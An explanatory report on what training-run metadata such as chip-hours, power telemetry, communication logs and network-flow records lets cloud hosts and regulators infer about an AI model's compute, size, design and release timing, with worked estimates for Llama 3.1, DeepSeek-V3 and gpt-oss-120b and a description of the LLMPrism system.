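# What AI training-run metadata reveals to hosts and inspectors

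## What records a training run leaves, and who holds them

Training a large AI model occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the systems that schedule and power those chips and bill for their use keep records throughout. These records, which engineers call metadata, cover how many chips ran, for how long, at what power, and which machines exchanged traffic. They don't include code, training data or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

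Companies other than the developer hold much of this metadata, because many developers rent their chips. The host operator, the company that runs the data center where another firm trains its model, holds records on its customer, and some hosts also build rival models. Governments have taken an interest in the same records. An inspector, a person or body entitled by law or agreement to check how firms use AI chips, could work from them without examining the model itself. But the records may also reveal how large the model is, how its developer designed it, how training is going and when the product will come out.

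### From reservation to release

A training run is one continuous effort to train a model on a set of chips, restarts included. The first record it leaves is the developer's order to a host for a number of chips of a certain type, linked by a fast network, for a certain period. Such orders are usually measured in chip-hours. A chip-hour is one AI chip allocated for one hour, whether it works or sits idle, so ten thousand chips held for 60 days make 14.4 million chip-hours. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of cloud companies as intermediaries for AI regulation, report that hosts can bill on-demand machines in increments of seconds to hours, and reserved ones in increments of days to months. The order is informative before any training starts because, they argue, a customer that wants tens of thousands of chips on a high-bandwidth network is much more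 likely than others to be planning large-scale training.

Software assigns chips to jobs, which produces a scheduling record of which chips went to which customer or job, and when. The first long phase of training is pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large dataset. A frontier model is too big for one chip, so the developer splits the work across many chips according to a plan called the parallelism layout. Groups of chips may train separate copies of the model on different data (data parallelism), handle different groups of layers (pipeline parallelism) or share the calculations inside a layer (tensor parallelism). The chips calculate, exchange results and adjust the weights, and they repeat this cycle many thousands of times.

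The hardware produces telemetry, meaning routine readings of power, temperature, memory use and chip activity. Network equipment can also keep network-flow records, which show which machines exchanged data, when and how much, but not the content. Heim and colleagues expected frontier pretraining in 2024 to be distinguishable by its fairly constant chip throughput, traffic patterns that match the parallelism layout, and little communication with the outside Internet.

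Developers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic. The total over a run is its training compute, which an outsider can estimate from the number of chips, the running time and the utilisation. Utilisation, often called model FLOP utilisation or MFU, is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that the run achieves. The most common type of AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and the "GPU utilization" figure in most monitoring tools is not the same as MFU. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) defines that figure as the fraction of time in which at least one program was executing on the chip. A chip can therefore score 100% while most of its arithmetic units are idle. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, warns its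 customers about this in *Measure MFU and job performance*.

Runs of this size break down, and each breakdown leaves a dated record. Google Cloud's *Monitor Compute Engine instances and Slurm clusters* describes the interruption report that Google's cloud writes whenever it stops a rented machine. Each report lists the cause under one of six categories, which include planned maintenance, critical failure and the customer's own decision to restart, stop or delete the machine. A first diagnosis typically follows within an hour and the final one within 72 hours. The host can therefore distinguish hardware faults from deliberate stops, but it cannot tell from the category whether a customer stopped a machine because training had finished or because it had gone wrong. If a developer restarts its software without stopping the machine, there is no such report.

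A training job regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that point, so that it can resume after a breakdown. Each save produces a burst of writing to storage, and the size of the burst grows with the model's total parameters (its adjustable numbers). In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token, or fragment of text, through only some of its parts, the calculation per token depends instead on the active parameters, the ones used for that token. Checkpoints may show up in power readings too. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) examined intervals in which a live job did almost nothing while its chips kept drawing power. Of these intervals, 48% followed a transfer between the chip and the rest of its computer, and 17% followed a transfer to or from networked storage or a similar source. The study did not single out checkpoints,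 but saving one normally involves such transfers.

Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, and the developer scores the attempts and uses the scores to update the model's weights. The chips generate text as well as update weights, so the records resemble a mixture of training and ordinary use. This makes the phase harder to recognise. Heim and colleagues name only large-scale pretraining and inference (running a finished model) as workloads a host could probably identify.

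At release, the model moves to chips that serve users. Traffic with the outside world rises, which hosts can see because they meter data in and out of their clusters. The load also becomes less steady, because users arrive in bursts. On the academic cluster that Lei and colleagues studied, long-lived serving jobs used 48% of their energy while loaded but idle, compared with 6% for training jobs. They caution that a university cluster is not representative of industry, and the gap may be narrower at a company that packs its chips tightly. Hosts also get an earlier clue to a release, because a developer must book serving capacity before it can launch.

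### What hosts collected in 2024

Heim and colleagues sorted the data a host might hold into five categories. The table gives their examples and their judgment of current practice, which they based on published privacy policies and conversations with providers, including six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024. A node is a single computer in a data center, usually with several AI chips. Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses for training, such as the number of layers.

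| Category | Examples | Did hosts already collect it? | Could the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster-level | Power consumption, network use between nodes | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Node-level | Chip activity, memory bandwidth | Some hosts did | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
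| Workload-level | Code, data, hyperparameters | No; hosts typically cannot retain or inspect it | Not assessed |

Six interviews are weak evidence for statements about an industry, but the paper also has support from research that Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published on the technical data they collect from their clusters.

### What has changed since

The largest change concerns the traffic between chips. In most large runs on NVIDIA hardware, chips exchange results through NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library. Newer versions let a plug-in observe each exchange from inside the customer's own job. NVIDIA says its own tool for this tracks the type, size and bandwidth of operations for every rank, which is one process in the job and usually corresponds to one chip. Hosts want this information to find stragglers, slow chips that hold back thousands of others without crashing.

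Google Cloud installs such a plug-in, called CoMMA, and switches it on in several of its standard software images. By default, it logs each operation with its metadata and completion time and exports the logs to Google's services, according to Google Cloud's *Enable, disable, and configure CoMMA*. A customer can turn collection off, or keep the data in a local file that Google cannot see, but the straggler service then stops working on most machine types. Google Cloud's *AI Hypercomputer release notes* list the plug-in controls and straggler detection as generally available from July 2025, well after the interviews.

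CoreWeave announced its equivalent in *Mission Control and Telemetry Relay* in December 2025. The plug-in is on by default in current versions of CoreWeave's scheduling product, and *Enable GPU Straggler Detection* explains how to opt out. Nebius, another AI cloud, offers comparable telemetry only on request, according to its *NCCL Inspector* page.

These tools make the bottom rows of the table less clear-cut. CoreWeave's *GPU Straggler Detection* describes dashboards that update continuously from live jobs and show bandwidth and delay in a separate panel for each size of process group, such as tensor, pipeline and data parallel groups. Anyone with access to those panels can work out much of the parallelism layout. The layout is the developer's design choice, similar to the hyperparameters that Heim and colleagues classed as invisible to a host.

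At least one large cloud now routinely provides node-level readings too. For reserved capacity on its recent machine types, Google Cloud reports each GPU's power, temperature and activity, and the number of bytes sent within and between blocks of machines. On some types it also provides network-switch counters labelled with the customer's reservation. The *GCE GPU monitoring guide* classes the per-GPU metrics as out-of-band, meaning that they are gathered at the infrastructure layer, so disabling the communication plug-in does not stop their collection.

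### Other holders

The developer holds all the records, including the workload-level data and its own training logs. If it also owns the data center, there is no separate host, but the chip vendor may still hold some records. For example, to use NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service, a cluster's owner, operator or tenant installs an agent that streams GPU telemetry to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA receives telemetry only from machines that customers choose to enrol, and the agent's code is open to inspection.

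Companies that sell logging software to developers may also hold records of a run. Their products store loss curves (plots of how the model's error falls during training) and other measurements far more sensitive than power readings. In May 2025 CoreWeave bought one such company, Weights & Biases. Weights & Biases' *Visualize CoreWeave infrastructure alerts* describes how customers who enable the link can now see CoreWeave's hardware alerts on their own training plots. Both sets of records are now within one company, though this does not show that the host reads its customers' logs. An electricity supplier knows a site's power draw and little else.

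### From coarse to fine

How much anyone can infer from a record depends on how detailed it is. The least detailed is a site's total power draw, which combines every tenant's use unless the site has only one tenant. Chip-hours are more detailed because they are totaled for each customer over a billing period. Scheduling records are more detailed still, because they divide that total into jobs, each with a start time, an end time and a list of machines.

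The next level down is the chip readings. Cankur and colleagues used readings taken every 10 seconds over one month in 2025 on Perlmutter, a US government supercomputer with 1,792 GPU nodes. Job names appeared only in the scheduling record, which had no hardware data, so the team matched the two records by machine and time. This gave them a profile of each of 75,703 jobs, including whether arithmetic or memory speed limited it. A host with both records can do the same, which makes the scheduling record more valuable than it looks.

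Lei and colleagues took readings once per second on 756 GPUs for 31 days in February and March 2026. Their collector used less than 0.05% of a machine's processor time and produced 162 GB in total, so overhead is not a major obstacle to recording at this rate. The readings could not show events shorter than a second. Network-flow records and NCCL logs are more detailed, because they can show individual exchanges between particular machines or chips.

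A holder of detailed records can always add them up into coarse ones, but recovering the detail from coarse records requires assumptions. The holder can therefore limit what it reveals through aggregation, which means reporting totals over several firms, jobs or periods instead of the separate records. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators could follow national trends from aggregated and anonymised usage statistics without intruding on company secrets. Delayed reporting keeps the detail but releases a record only after a fixed time, relying on the information being out of date by then.

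### Trade secrets and the word "non-confidential"

US and EU law both broadly define a trade secret as information that has economic value because competitors do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Even a number or a date can qualify, and the owner can share it with a supplier under a duty of confidence without losing the protection.

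AI developers treat basic facts about their models this way. In the best-known case, OpenAI declined to give GPT-4's architecture, size, hardware, training compute or training method in its March 2023 technical report, citing competition as well as safety. A rival could use such facts to decide how much to spend and which design to copy. A rival that knew a release date in advance could time its own launch around it.

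Heim and colleagues nevertheless describe the data in their scheme as "non-confidential information", because hosts already have most of it and a regulator needs only two results from it, the type of workload and the compute it used. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) makes a similar argument for a newer method. It calls chip readings "content-agnostic" because a program that classifies them never accesses weights, training data or hyperparameters.

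However, in a footnote to the node-level row of their table, Heim and colleagues warn that collecting and analyzing some metadata "could risk exposing details of the customer's data". They do not say which metadata or which details. Elsewhere, they ask hosts for clear terms of service and strict internal rules on how metadata is used.

The two positions are compatible only if "non-confidential" means that the host does not need to open the customer's files. Someone might still be able to infer the files' contents, or other facts the developer guards, without opening them. Training compute is clearly one such fact, since the scheme exists to measure it and OpenAI withheld it. Whether a host or inspector can also infer architecture, progress and release dates is still disputed, and depends on how detailed a record they need for a reliable inference.

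## Calculations of model scale from chip counts and running time

A host can calculate a run's training compute with a single multiplication, using its own records and an estimate of utilisation. Model size is much harder to determine from the same records. The true figures are public for a few models, so the arithmetic can be checked.

### From chip-hours to training compute

Training compute is the product of four quantities:

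training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

The manufacturer publishes a chip's peak speed. NVIDIA rates its H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format, and at 1,979 trillion in FP8, an 8-bit format that is faster but less precise. An H100 running at 40% of its BF16 peak performs about 1.4×10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour.

Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. They suggest that hosts do it from billing records and assume an average utilisation, because bills don't record it. They treat the result as an upper limit for any one job, since the customer may have divided its chips among several smaller runs or used some of them to serve a finished model. However, the limit covers only that host's chips, so if a developer splits a training run between two hosts, each sees only part of it.

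Even careful estimates of this kind can contain sizeable errors. The US government's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach it, at 34% utilisation. At 34% of the H100's BF16 peak, that many chips would perform about 1.6×10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so around 38,000 would be enough to reach the threshold.

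### From training compute to parameters and tokens

A common approximation connects the same total to the model itself:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

When a model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, adding about 4 FLOP per active parameter.

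The approximation is fairly good. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a hardware paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, lists the training compute per token for four models. For the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the listed figure is 2,448 billion FLOP, and six times the parameter count is 2,430 billion. The listed figure is 13% higher than the approximation for DeepSeek-V3, 23% higher for DeepSeek-V2, and 9% lower for Qwen-72B.

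The approximation leaves out the computation for attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the same text. The amount depends on how much text the model processes at once. The figures in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* assume sequences of 4,096 tokens. In a benchmark of the same Llama model with 8,192-token sequences, NVIDIA uses a figure equivalent to about 2,650 billion FLOP per token, 9% above the approximation.

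Since both formulas describe the same quantity, they can be combined:

active parameters × training tokens ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation ÷ 6

A host knows most of the hardware figures needed to estimate a run's total compute, but that estimate gives only the product of the model's parameter count and the number of training tokens. A run of 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP could have trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, 200 billion on 32 trillion, or 810 billion on 7.8 trillion. At the same utilisation, all three would use the same number of chip-hours.

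### The compute-optimal ratio

To separate the two numbers, an outsider can assume that the developer divided its compute efficiently. With a fixed budget, a very large model sees too little text, while a very small one can't make full use of the text it sees. Somewhere in between is the compute-optimal size, which gives the lowest error for the money. A popular rule of thumb, from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, puts it at about 20 training tokens per parameter. Training compute is then 120 times the square of the parameter count, so:

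parameters ≈ √(training compute ÷ 120)

The estimated parameter count scales with the square root of compute, so if the compute estimate is 16% too high, the parameter count is only about 8% too high. A larger error can come from the assumed ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, which can be wrong by far more than 16%.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta estimated the best ratio of training tokens to parameters for its own models. Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, with compute budgets from 6×10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, and found the best size at each budget. It then extended the trend to its planned budget of 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times the largest test budget. The trend predicted a best size of 402 billion parameters, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. That is 41 tokens per parameter, about twice the Chinchilla figure.

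The token count predicted by the trend is sensitive to small changes in the exponent. Meta gives the best number of tokens as 0.29 times the compute raised to the power 0.53. For 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, this published formula gives about 10.5 trillion tokens, over a third less than Meta's own answer. Rounding of the exponent must account for some of this gap, because at this scale raising the exponent by 0.01 raises the token count by about 80%. An outsider without the developer's test runs has even less information for estimating the token count.

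Developers also have good reasons to depart from the optimum. Meta found that at larger compute budgets, error varies less with model size near the optimum, so a somewhat smaller or larger model performs almost as well. Smaller models are also cheaper to run. Meta trained its smaller Llama models for much longer than the compute-optimal point because they then outperform compute-optimal models that cost the same to run.

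### A test on Llama 3.1

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test because its details are public, though it dates from 2024 and is no longer near the frontier. It is a dense model, so every parameter is active for every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, using up to 16,384 H100s, and reports 38% to 43% utilisation depending on the stage of training. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's model card, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model.

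At 40% utilisation, those hours come to 4.4×10²⁵ FLOP. Meta reports 3.8×10²⁵, which matches six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A host that knew only the chip-hours and guessed the utilisation well would have overestimated the compute by 16%.

Meta's reported utilisation describes chips during training, not over all the chip-hours it counted. At the 41% utilisation reported for the main stage on 16,384 chips, 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP should have taken about 26 million chip-hours. Meta counted about 4.8 million more, which it doesn't break down. Restarts and idle chips probably account for some of these, and later stages such as fine-tuning may account for others. Averaged over all the chip-hours, utilisation was only 35%.

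The host's estimate of the parameter count is much less accurate. If the host assumes 20 tokens per parameter, its estimate of 4.4×10²⁵ FLOP implies 605 billion parameters. The true compute implies about 560 billion, so knowing the compute exactly would remove only about a fifth of the error. The rest of the error arises because Meta used 38.5 tokens per parameter rather than 20.

The two smaller Llama 3.1 models are a harder test. The table assumes that both were trained on the full Llama 3 corpus of about 15 trillion tokens.

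| Model | H100-hours | Compute at an assumed 40% | Compute from parameters and tokens | Utilisation over all hours | Inferred parameters, at 20 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 4.4×10²⁵ | 3.8×10²⁵ | 35% | 605 billion |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 1.0×10²⁵ | 6.3×10²⁴ | 25% | 288 billion |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 2.1×10²⁴ | 7.2×10²³ | 14% | 132 billion |

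For the smallest model, the inferred size is more than 16 times too large. Most of this error comes from the assumed ratio of tokens to parameters, since Meta used nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. But the estimate of compute is also almost three times too high. Some of the 1.46 million hours may have gone to work outside the main run, and it's impossible to tell how much from chip-hours alone. Assuming 40% utilization works well for a developer's largest and most carefully tuned run, but it can be far off for the developer's other models.

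### Why sparse models defeat the inference

Llama 3.1 is a simpler case because it is dense and has only one parameter count to estimate. A mixture-of-experts model has a total parameter count and a smaller count of parameters active for each token, and training compute depends on the active count.

DeepSeek (2024) trained DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model's technical report lists 2.788 million chip-hours in total: 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. Training used H800 chips, a variant of the H100 with slower links between chips to comply with regulations. The speeds and utilisation in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* imply that the H800's BF16 peak is effectively the same as the H100's.

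At 40% utilisation, the hours give 4.0×10²⁴ FLOP, while the approximation from active parameters and tokens gives 3.3×10²⁴. The approximation causes much of this gap. Using the listed figure of 250 billion FLOP per token instead gives 3.7×10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, which matches the result from the pretraining hours at the measured utilisation of 38.94%.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people have questioned DeepSeek's figures, though the figures are at least consistent with one another. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. That works out to about 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which matches the rate in the technical report. DeepSeek supplied both numbers, so the match isn't independent confirmation. It also suggests that the published hours include almost no lost time, whereas a host would bill for every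 hour the chips were reserved.

If an outsider assumes 20 tokens per parameter, 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP gives about 166 billion parameters. This is more than four times DeepSeek's active count of 37 billion and about a quarter of its total of 671 billion. DeepSeek used 400 tokens per active parameter but only 22 per total parameter. The assumed ratio is therefore nearly right for the total count, but the compute formula uses the active count. As a result, the estimate is close to the geometric mean of the two counts, √(37 × 671), or about 158 billion.

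Intel's experiments on Aurora, a US supercomputer, show the problem more starkly. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes two models trained on the same 4 trillion tokens with the same number of processors. One was dense, with 1 billion parameters. The other had 7 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. By the approximation, both runs took 2.4×10²² FLOP, despite the sevenfold difference in size. The team also trained another model, with 220 billion parameters and 10 billion active, but stopped after 100 billion tokens. That run took only about 6×10²¹ FLOP, a quarter as much as the 1-billion-parameter model, so ranking these three models by training compute would put the largest last.

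Even an outsider who learned a model's active parameter count would have to guess the total. The total is 11 times the active count in DeepSeek-V2, 18 times in DeepSeek-V3 and 22 times in Intel's largest model.

A host could estimate a model's total parameter count from the size of the checkpoints that a run writes to storage, but it would need to know how the developer stores each number. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a checkpoint size of 60.8 GiB for a model with 116.8 billion parameters. That is about 4.5 bits per parameter, because OpenAI compressed most of the weights. At 16 bits each, the same weights would take up 218 GiB. A checkpoint saved during training is usually larger still, since it also holds the working values that the training software needs to resume the run.

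### Utilisation and peak speed in sparse models

Sparse models also make the estimate of compute less certain, because their utilisation varies more. Chips lose time sending each token to the experts (the separate parts of the model) that will process it. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compared small models matched by size, language coverage and length of training. Across 100 such comparisons, models with 4, 16 and 32 experts typically took 1.17, 1.44 and 1.69 times as many GPU-hours as models with one. Some of the increase may be extra arithmetic rather than lost efficiency, and the runs were tiny, at about 5,900 H100-hours in total. But a host that assumed the same utilisation for all of them would mistake much of the extra time for extra training.

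*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) models the cost of a training run as its compute divided by its utilisation, and uses predicted utilisation to choose between sparse model designs. The predictions ranked the designs correctly in four real pretraining runs. A developer that plans this way picks the model that trains best on its own cluster, which may differ from the one a compute-optimal rule would suggest. An outsider estimating the model's scale would therefore need to know the cluster as well as the compute budget.

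The estimate also depends on how utilisation is defined. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives two figures for the same run, 38.94% and 43.73%. The higher figure counts all the comparisons between tokens in attention, while the lower counts only the half that compare a token with earlier ones. Both are percentages of the BF16 peak, although DeepSeek trained in FP8. An outsider who knew about the FP8 training and applied 40% to the FP8 peak would get 7.9×10²⁴ FLOP, roughly twice the correct estimate.

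The amount of computation in a chip-hour depends on the chip. A host knows which chips it rented out, but a reader of combined industry figures may not. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports benchmarks of DeepSeek-V3 training on three generations of NVIDIA hardware. Each H100 sustained 368 trillion FLOP per second, each GB200 1,048 trillion and each GB300 1,233 trillion. An hour on a GB300 therefore did more than three times the work of an hour on an H100, and an estimate based on chip-hours alone could be off by that factor. The absolute speeds may be optimistic, because the benchmarks forced an even spread of tokens across experts, which real runs don't always achieve.

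### A withheld number: the tokens behind gpt-oss-120b

If the developer publishes the parameter count, the same arithmetic gives the number of training tokens instead. For example, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, so anyone can count its parameters. OpenAI also disclosed that the training run took 2.1 million H100-hours, but it described the dataset only as "trillions of tokens".

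The model has 5.13 billion active parameters, so the approximation gives about 31 billion FLOP per token. At their BF16 peak, the chips could have performed 7.5×10²⁴ FLOP in the reported hours. The table shows the token count at three levels of utilisation, assuming first that all the hours went to pretraining and then that half went to reinforcement learning.

| Utilisation | Compute over all hours | Tokens, all hours for pretraining | Tokens, half the hours for pretraining |
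|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5×10²⁴ | 49 trillion | 24 trillion |
| 30% | 2.2×10²⁴ | 73 trillion | 36 trillion |
| 40% | 3.0×10²⁴ | 97 trillion | 49 trillion |

The figure of one half is only an illustration. OpenAI gives the hours in the pretraining part of the card and describes reinforcement learning separately, which suggests that the hours cover pretraining alone. But it writes that the "training run" needed 2.1 million hours "to complete", which could include both stages. The reinforcement learning stage may have been substantial, because OpenAI says it used techniques similar to those for o3, its reasoning model.

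Reinforcement learning also makes the estimate less precise. The approximation counts a forward and a backward calculation for every token, but in reinforcement learning the model first has to generate its attempts, which needs only the forward calculation, about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. It generates them one token at a time, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calls the speed of this step a critical bottleneck. Even if the number of hours spent on this step is known, the same formula therefore can't convert them into training tokens.

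The token counts in the table are probably all too high. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 each used about 15 trillion tokens. For gpt-oss-120b to have used 15 trillion, its utilisation over all the hours would have to be only about 6%. This seems low, but utilisation can fall below the lower limit of 20%, since it was 14% for Llama 3.1 8B. If attention and other operations add 13% to 23% to the compute per token, as in DeepSeek's models, every count in the table falls by 11% to 19%.

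OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model in the same release, needed "almost 10x fewer" hours than the larger one. It has 3.61 billion active parameters, 70% as many as the larger model. If utilisation was equal, the larger model must have seen about seven times as many tokens. Alternatively, the larger model may have run much less efficiently. It has 128 experts in each block of the network, while the smaller one has 32, and *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* found that GPU-hours rise with the number of experts. Chip-hours can't show which explanation is right, but they make it unlikely that OpenAI trained both models on the same amount of data with the same efficiency.

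A host in this position could estimate that the token count, which OpenAI chose not to publish, was probably in the tens of trillions rather than the hundreds of trillions. If the host had already handled a similar run for the same developer, and that run's details had since become public, it could calculate the developer's usual utilisation and use it to estimate the new run's token count more precisely.

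### What an inspector can do with the product

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system for verifying rules on large training runs, which could include rules on a model's total chip-hours or training compute. An inspector can check these with the hardware side of the calculation alone, without separating parameters from tokens. Other rules concern the training data or the developer's settings. For those, the arithmetic above can't replace the full transcript of the run that Shavit would have the developer keep, including data, settings and intermediate copies of the weights.

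Chip counts and running time can, however, expose an inconsistent declaration. If a developer declares a model's active parameters and training tokens, and the host supplies the chip-hours, an inspector can calculate the utilisation these figures imply. For the published Llama 3.1 405B figures it is 35%, which is plausible. If the developer of a model like gpt-oss-120b declared 15 trillion tokens, the inspector would get 6% and could reasonably ask what else the chips were doing. The answer might be reinforcement learning, failed runs or a poorly tuned system, so a low figure justifies questions but doesn't prove the declaration false. A figure above 100% is impossible, so it would mean that the declaration was wrong or that some of the training took place on chips the host didn't know about.

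The following table shows how much an error in each input changes the result when the other inputs are correct. The last column assumes 20 tokens per parameter.

| Input | Mistake in a worked case | Effect on estimated compute | Effect on estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | Assuming 40%, when it was 35% (Llama 3.1 405B) or 14% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 16% to 190% too high | 8% to 70% too high |
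| Way of counting attention | Using 43.73% for DeepSeek-V3 in place of 38.94% | 12% too high | 6% too high |
| Number format | Applying a BF16 utilisation to the FP8 peak | Twice too high | 41% too high |
| Chip type | Treating GB300-hours as H100-hours | 70% too low | 45% too low |
| Share of hours spent on reinforcement learning | Assuming none, when it was half | Pretraining compute twice too high | 41% too high |
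| 6 FLOP per parameter per token | True figure between 5.5 (Qwen-72B) and 7.4 (DeepSeek-V2) | None | 5% too low to 11% too high |
| Tokens per parameter | Assuming 20, when it was 38.5 (Llama 3.1 405B) or 400 per active parameter (DeepSeek-V3) | None | 39% too high; 4.5 times the active count |
| Ratio of total to active parameters | Assuming a dense model, when the total was 18 times the active count (DeepSeek-V3) or 23 times (gpt-oss-120b) | None | Total count remains unknown |

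## Experiments on power, utilisation and network records

Several research teams have tested what an outsider can work out from chip readings and network-flow records, which are more detailed than chip-hours. The teams could use chip readings to recognise models they already had examples of. One team recovered much of a job's parallelism layout from network records without any examples, and a layout gives a host far more information for its calculations.

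### Recognising models from chip readings

An early public test came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released hardware readings from 3,430 training jobs and asked other researchers to identify the model in each. The team had run and labelled the jobs itself, on machines with two NVIDIA V100 chips each. The jobs trained ten common neural networks for images, text and graphs. Counting versions of a network separately gave 26 classes, the largest with about 7% of the jobs.

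Seven sensors on each chip recorded chip activity, memory activity, free memory, used memory, chip temperature, memory temperature and power. Each sample lasted about 60 seconds and held 540 readings per sensor. The best of the team's own methods reduced a sample to 28 numbers, which described how much each sensor's readings varied and how closely each pair of sensors moved together. A random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, then assigned the sample to one of the 26 classes. It was right for 93.02% of samples from the middle of a job, but for only 81.80% of samples from the first minute. Tang and colleagues suggest that a job's first minute is spent loading and preparing data, which looks much the same whatever the model.

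Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, later reached at least 95% accuracy on the same jobs. They used each job's whole history instead of a single minute, divided it into equal windows and kept only the average or the spread of the readings in each. Using 100 windows per job worked about as well as using 1,000.

These accuracies may be somewhat inflated. Many jobs used several chips, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 chip records. Weiss and colleagues divided the records into training and test sets with a tool that balances the classes but doesn't keep a job's chips together. The classifier was therefore probably tested on records from some chips after being trained on records from others in the same job, and it might do worse on an entirely new job.

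Some of the 26 classes differ mainly in size. For instance, three are versions of the VGG image network with 11, 16 and 19 layers, and nine are versions of another network, U-Net. The readings must therefore contain some information about a model's size, at least for someone with labelled examples of each version.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026) tested a simpler question, whether a chip is training a model or doing other work, and reported 98.2% accuracy from nine readings taken once a second.

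### Recognition and measurement

The classifier in the MIT tests was trained on 26 known models, so it will assign any job to one of those 26, even if the job is training something completely different. A new frontier model would not be in the training set, so a host can't use this method to determine its number of layers or parameters.

A host could build its own list from a developer's earlier runs, once the details of those models became public. But matching a new run against it would be harder than in the MIT tests, where a whole model usually fitted on one chip. In a frontier run, each chip holds a small piece of the model and spends most of its time multiplying large matrices. Two large models cut into similar pieces could produce nearly the same readings on any one chip.

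Very fast power readings don't necessarily solve this. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sampled the power of AMD MI300X chips every one to two milliseconds while the chips ran 18 programs. It grouped the programs by how often their power reached different multiples of the chip's rated limit. The image generator Stable Diffusion and the language model LLaMA were in the same group as LULESH and LAMMPS, which simulate fluids and molecules. LLaMA also changed groups when it handled more requests at once.

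Jain and colleagues wanted to manage power, so grouping unlike programs together was useful to them. Their three groups are broad, and a finer comparison might have separated the programs within each one. But the results show that a similar power profile is poor evidence of a similar model, and that a different profile may reflect only different settings.

### How LLMPrism reconstructs a training job

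Network records reveal more because a developer has to connect its chips in a way that follows the structure of the model. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, May 2025) describes a system that exploits this. The team came from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud, which had been running the system on a large training platform since October 2024.

LLMPrism is designed to find slow machines and network faults. Customers on such platforms don't tell the host how many machines each job uses or how they have divided the model, for privacy reasons according to Jiang and colleagues. LLMPrism infers these details from flow records, which the host collects by having its network switches copy parts of the traffic to a separate server. Each record contains a start time, duration, size, source, destination and list of switches. Collecting the records requires no changes to the customer's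 software and barely slows the job.

LLMPrism first groups any chips that exchange data and merges groups that share a chip. About a minute of traffic is enough to do this, because chips in different jobs don't need to exchange data.

This first pass can split one job into several groups. Chips that share the calculations inside a layer (tensor parallelism) usually sit in the same machine, so their traffic doesn't reach the switches. If all eight chips in a machine share each layer, the first chip may communicate across the network only with the first chips of other machines, the second only with the second chips, and so on. To reunite the job, LLMPrism merges groups that occupy exactly the same machines. The number of groups before merging is a clue to how many chips share each layer, though LLMPrism doesn't use it that way.

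LLMPrism then looks for the boundaries between training steps, the repeated cycles that each end with an update of the model's weights. For every pair of communicating chips, it measures the gaps between flows, which are much shorter within a step than between steps. It estimates the probability that the pattern of gaps has just changed, and marks a boundary when this probability exceeds 95%.

After dividing the traffic into steps, LLMPrism can distinguish two kinds of connection. Chips that hold neighbouring groups of layers (pipeline parallelism) exchange intermediate results in small transfers of constant size. Chips that hold the same part of different copies of the model (data parallelism) combine their results at the end of the step, which involves far more data, usually sent in flows of several sizes. LLMPrism counts the different flow sizes between each pair of chips in each step.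 If the usual count is one, it labels the pair's traffic as pipeline parallelism, and otherwise as data parallelism.

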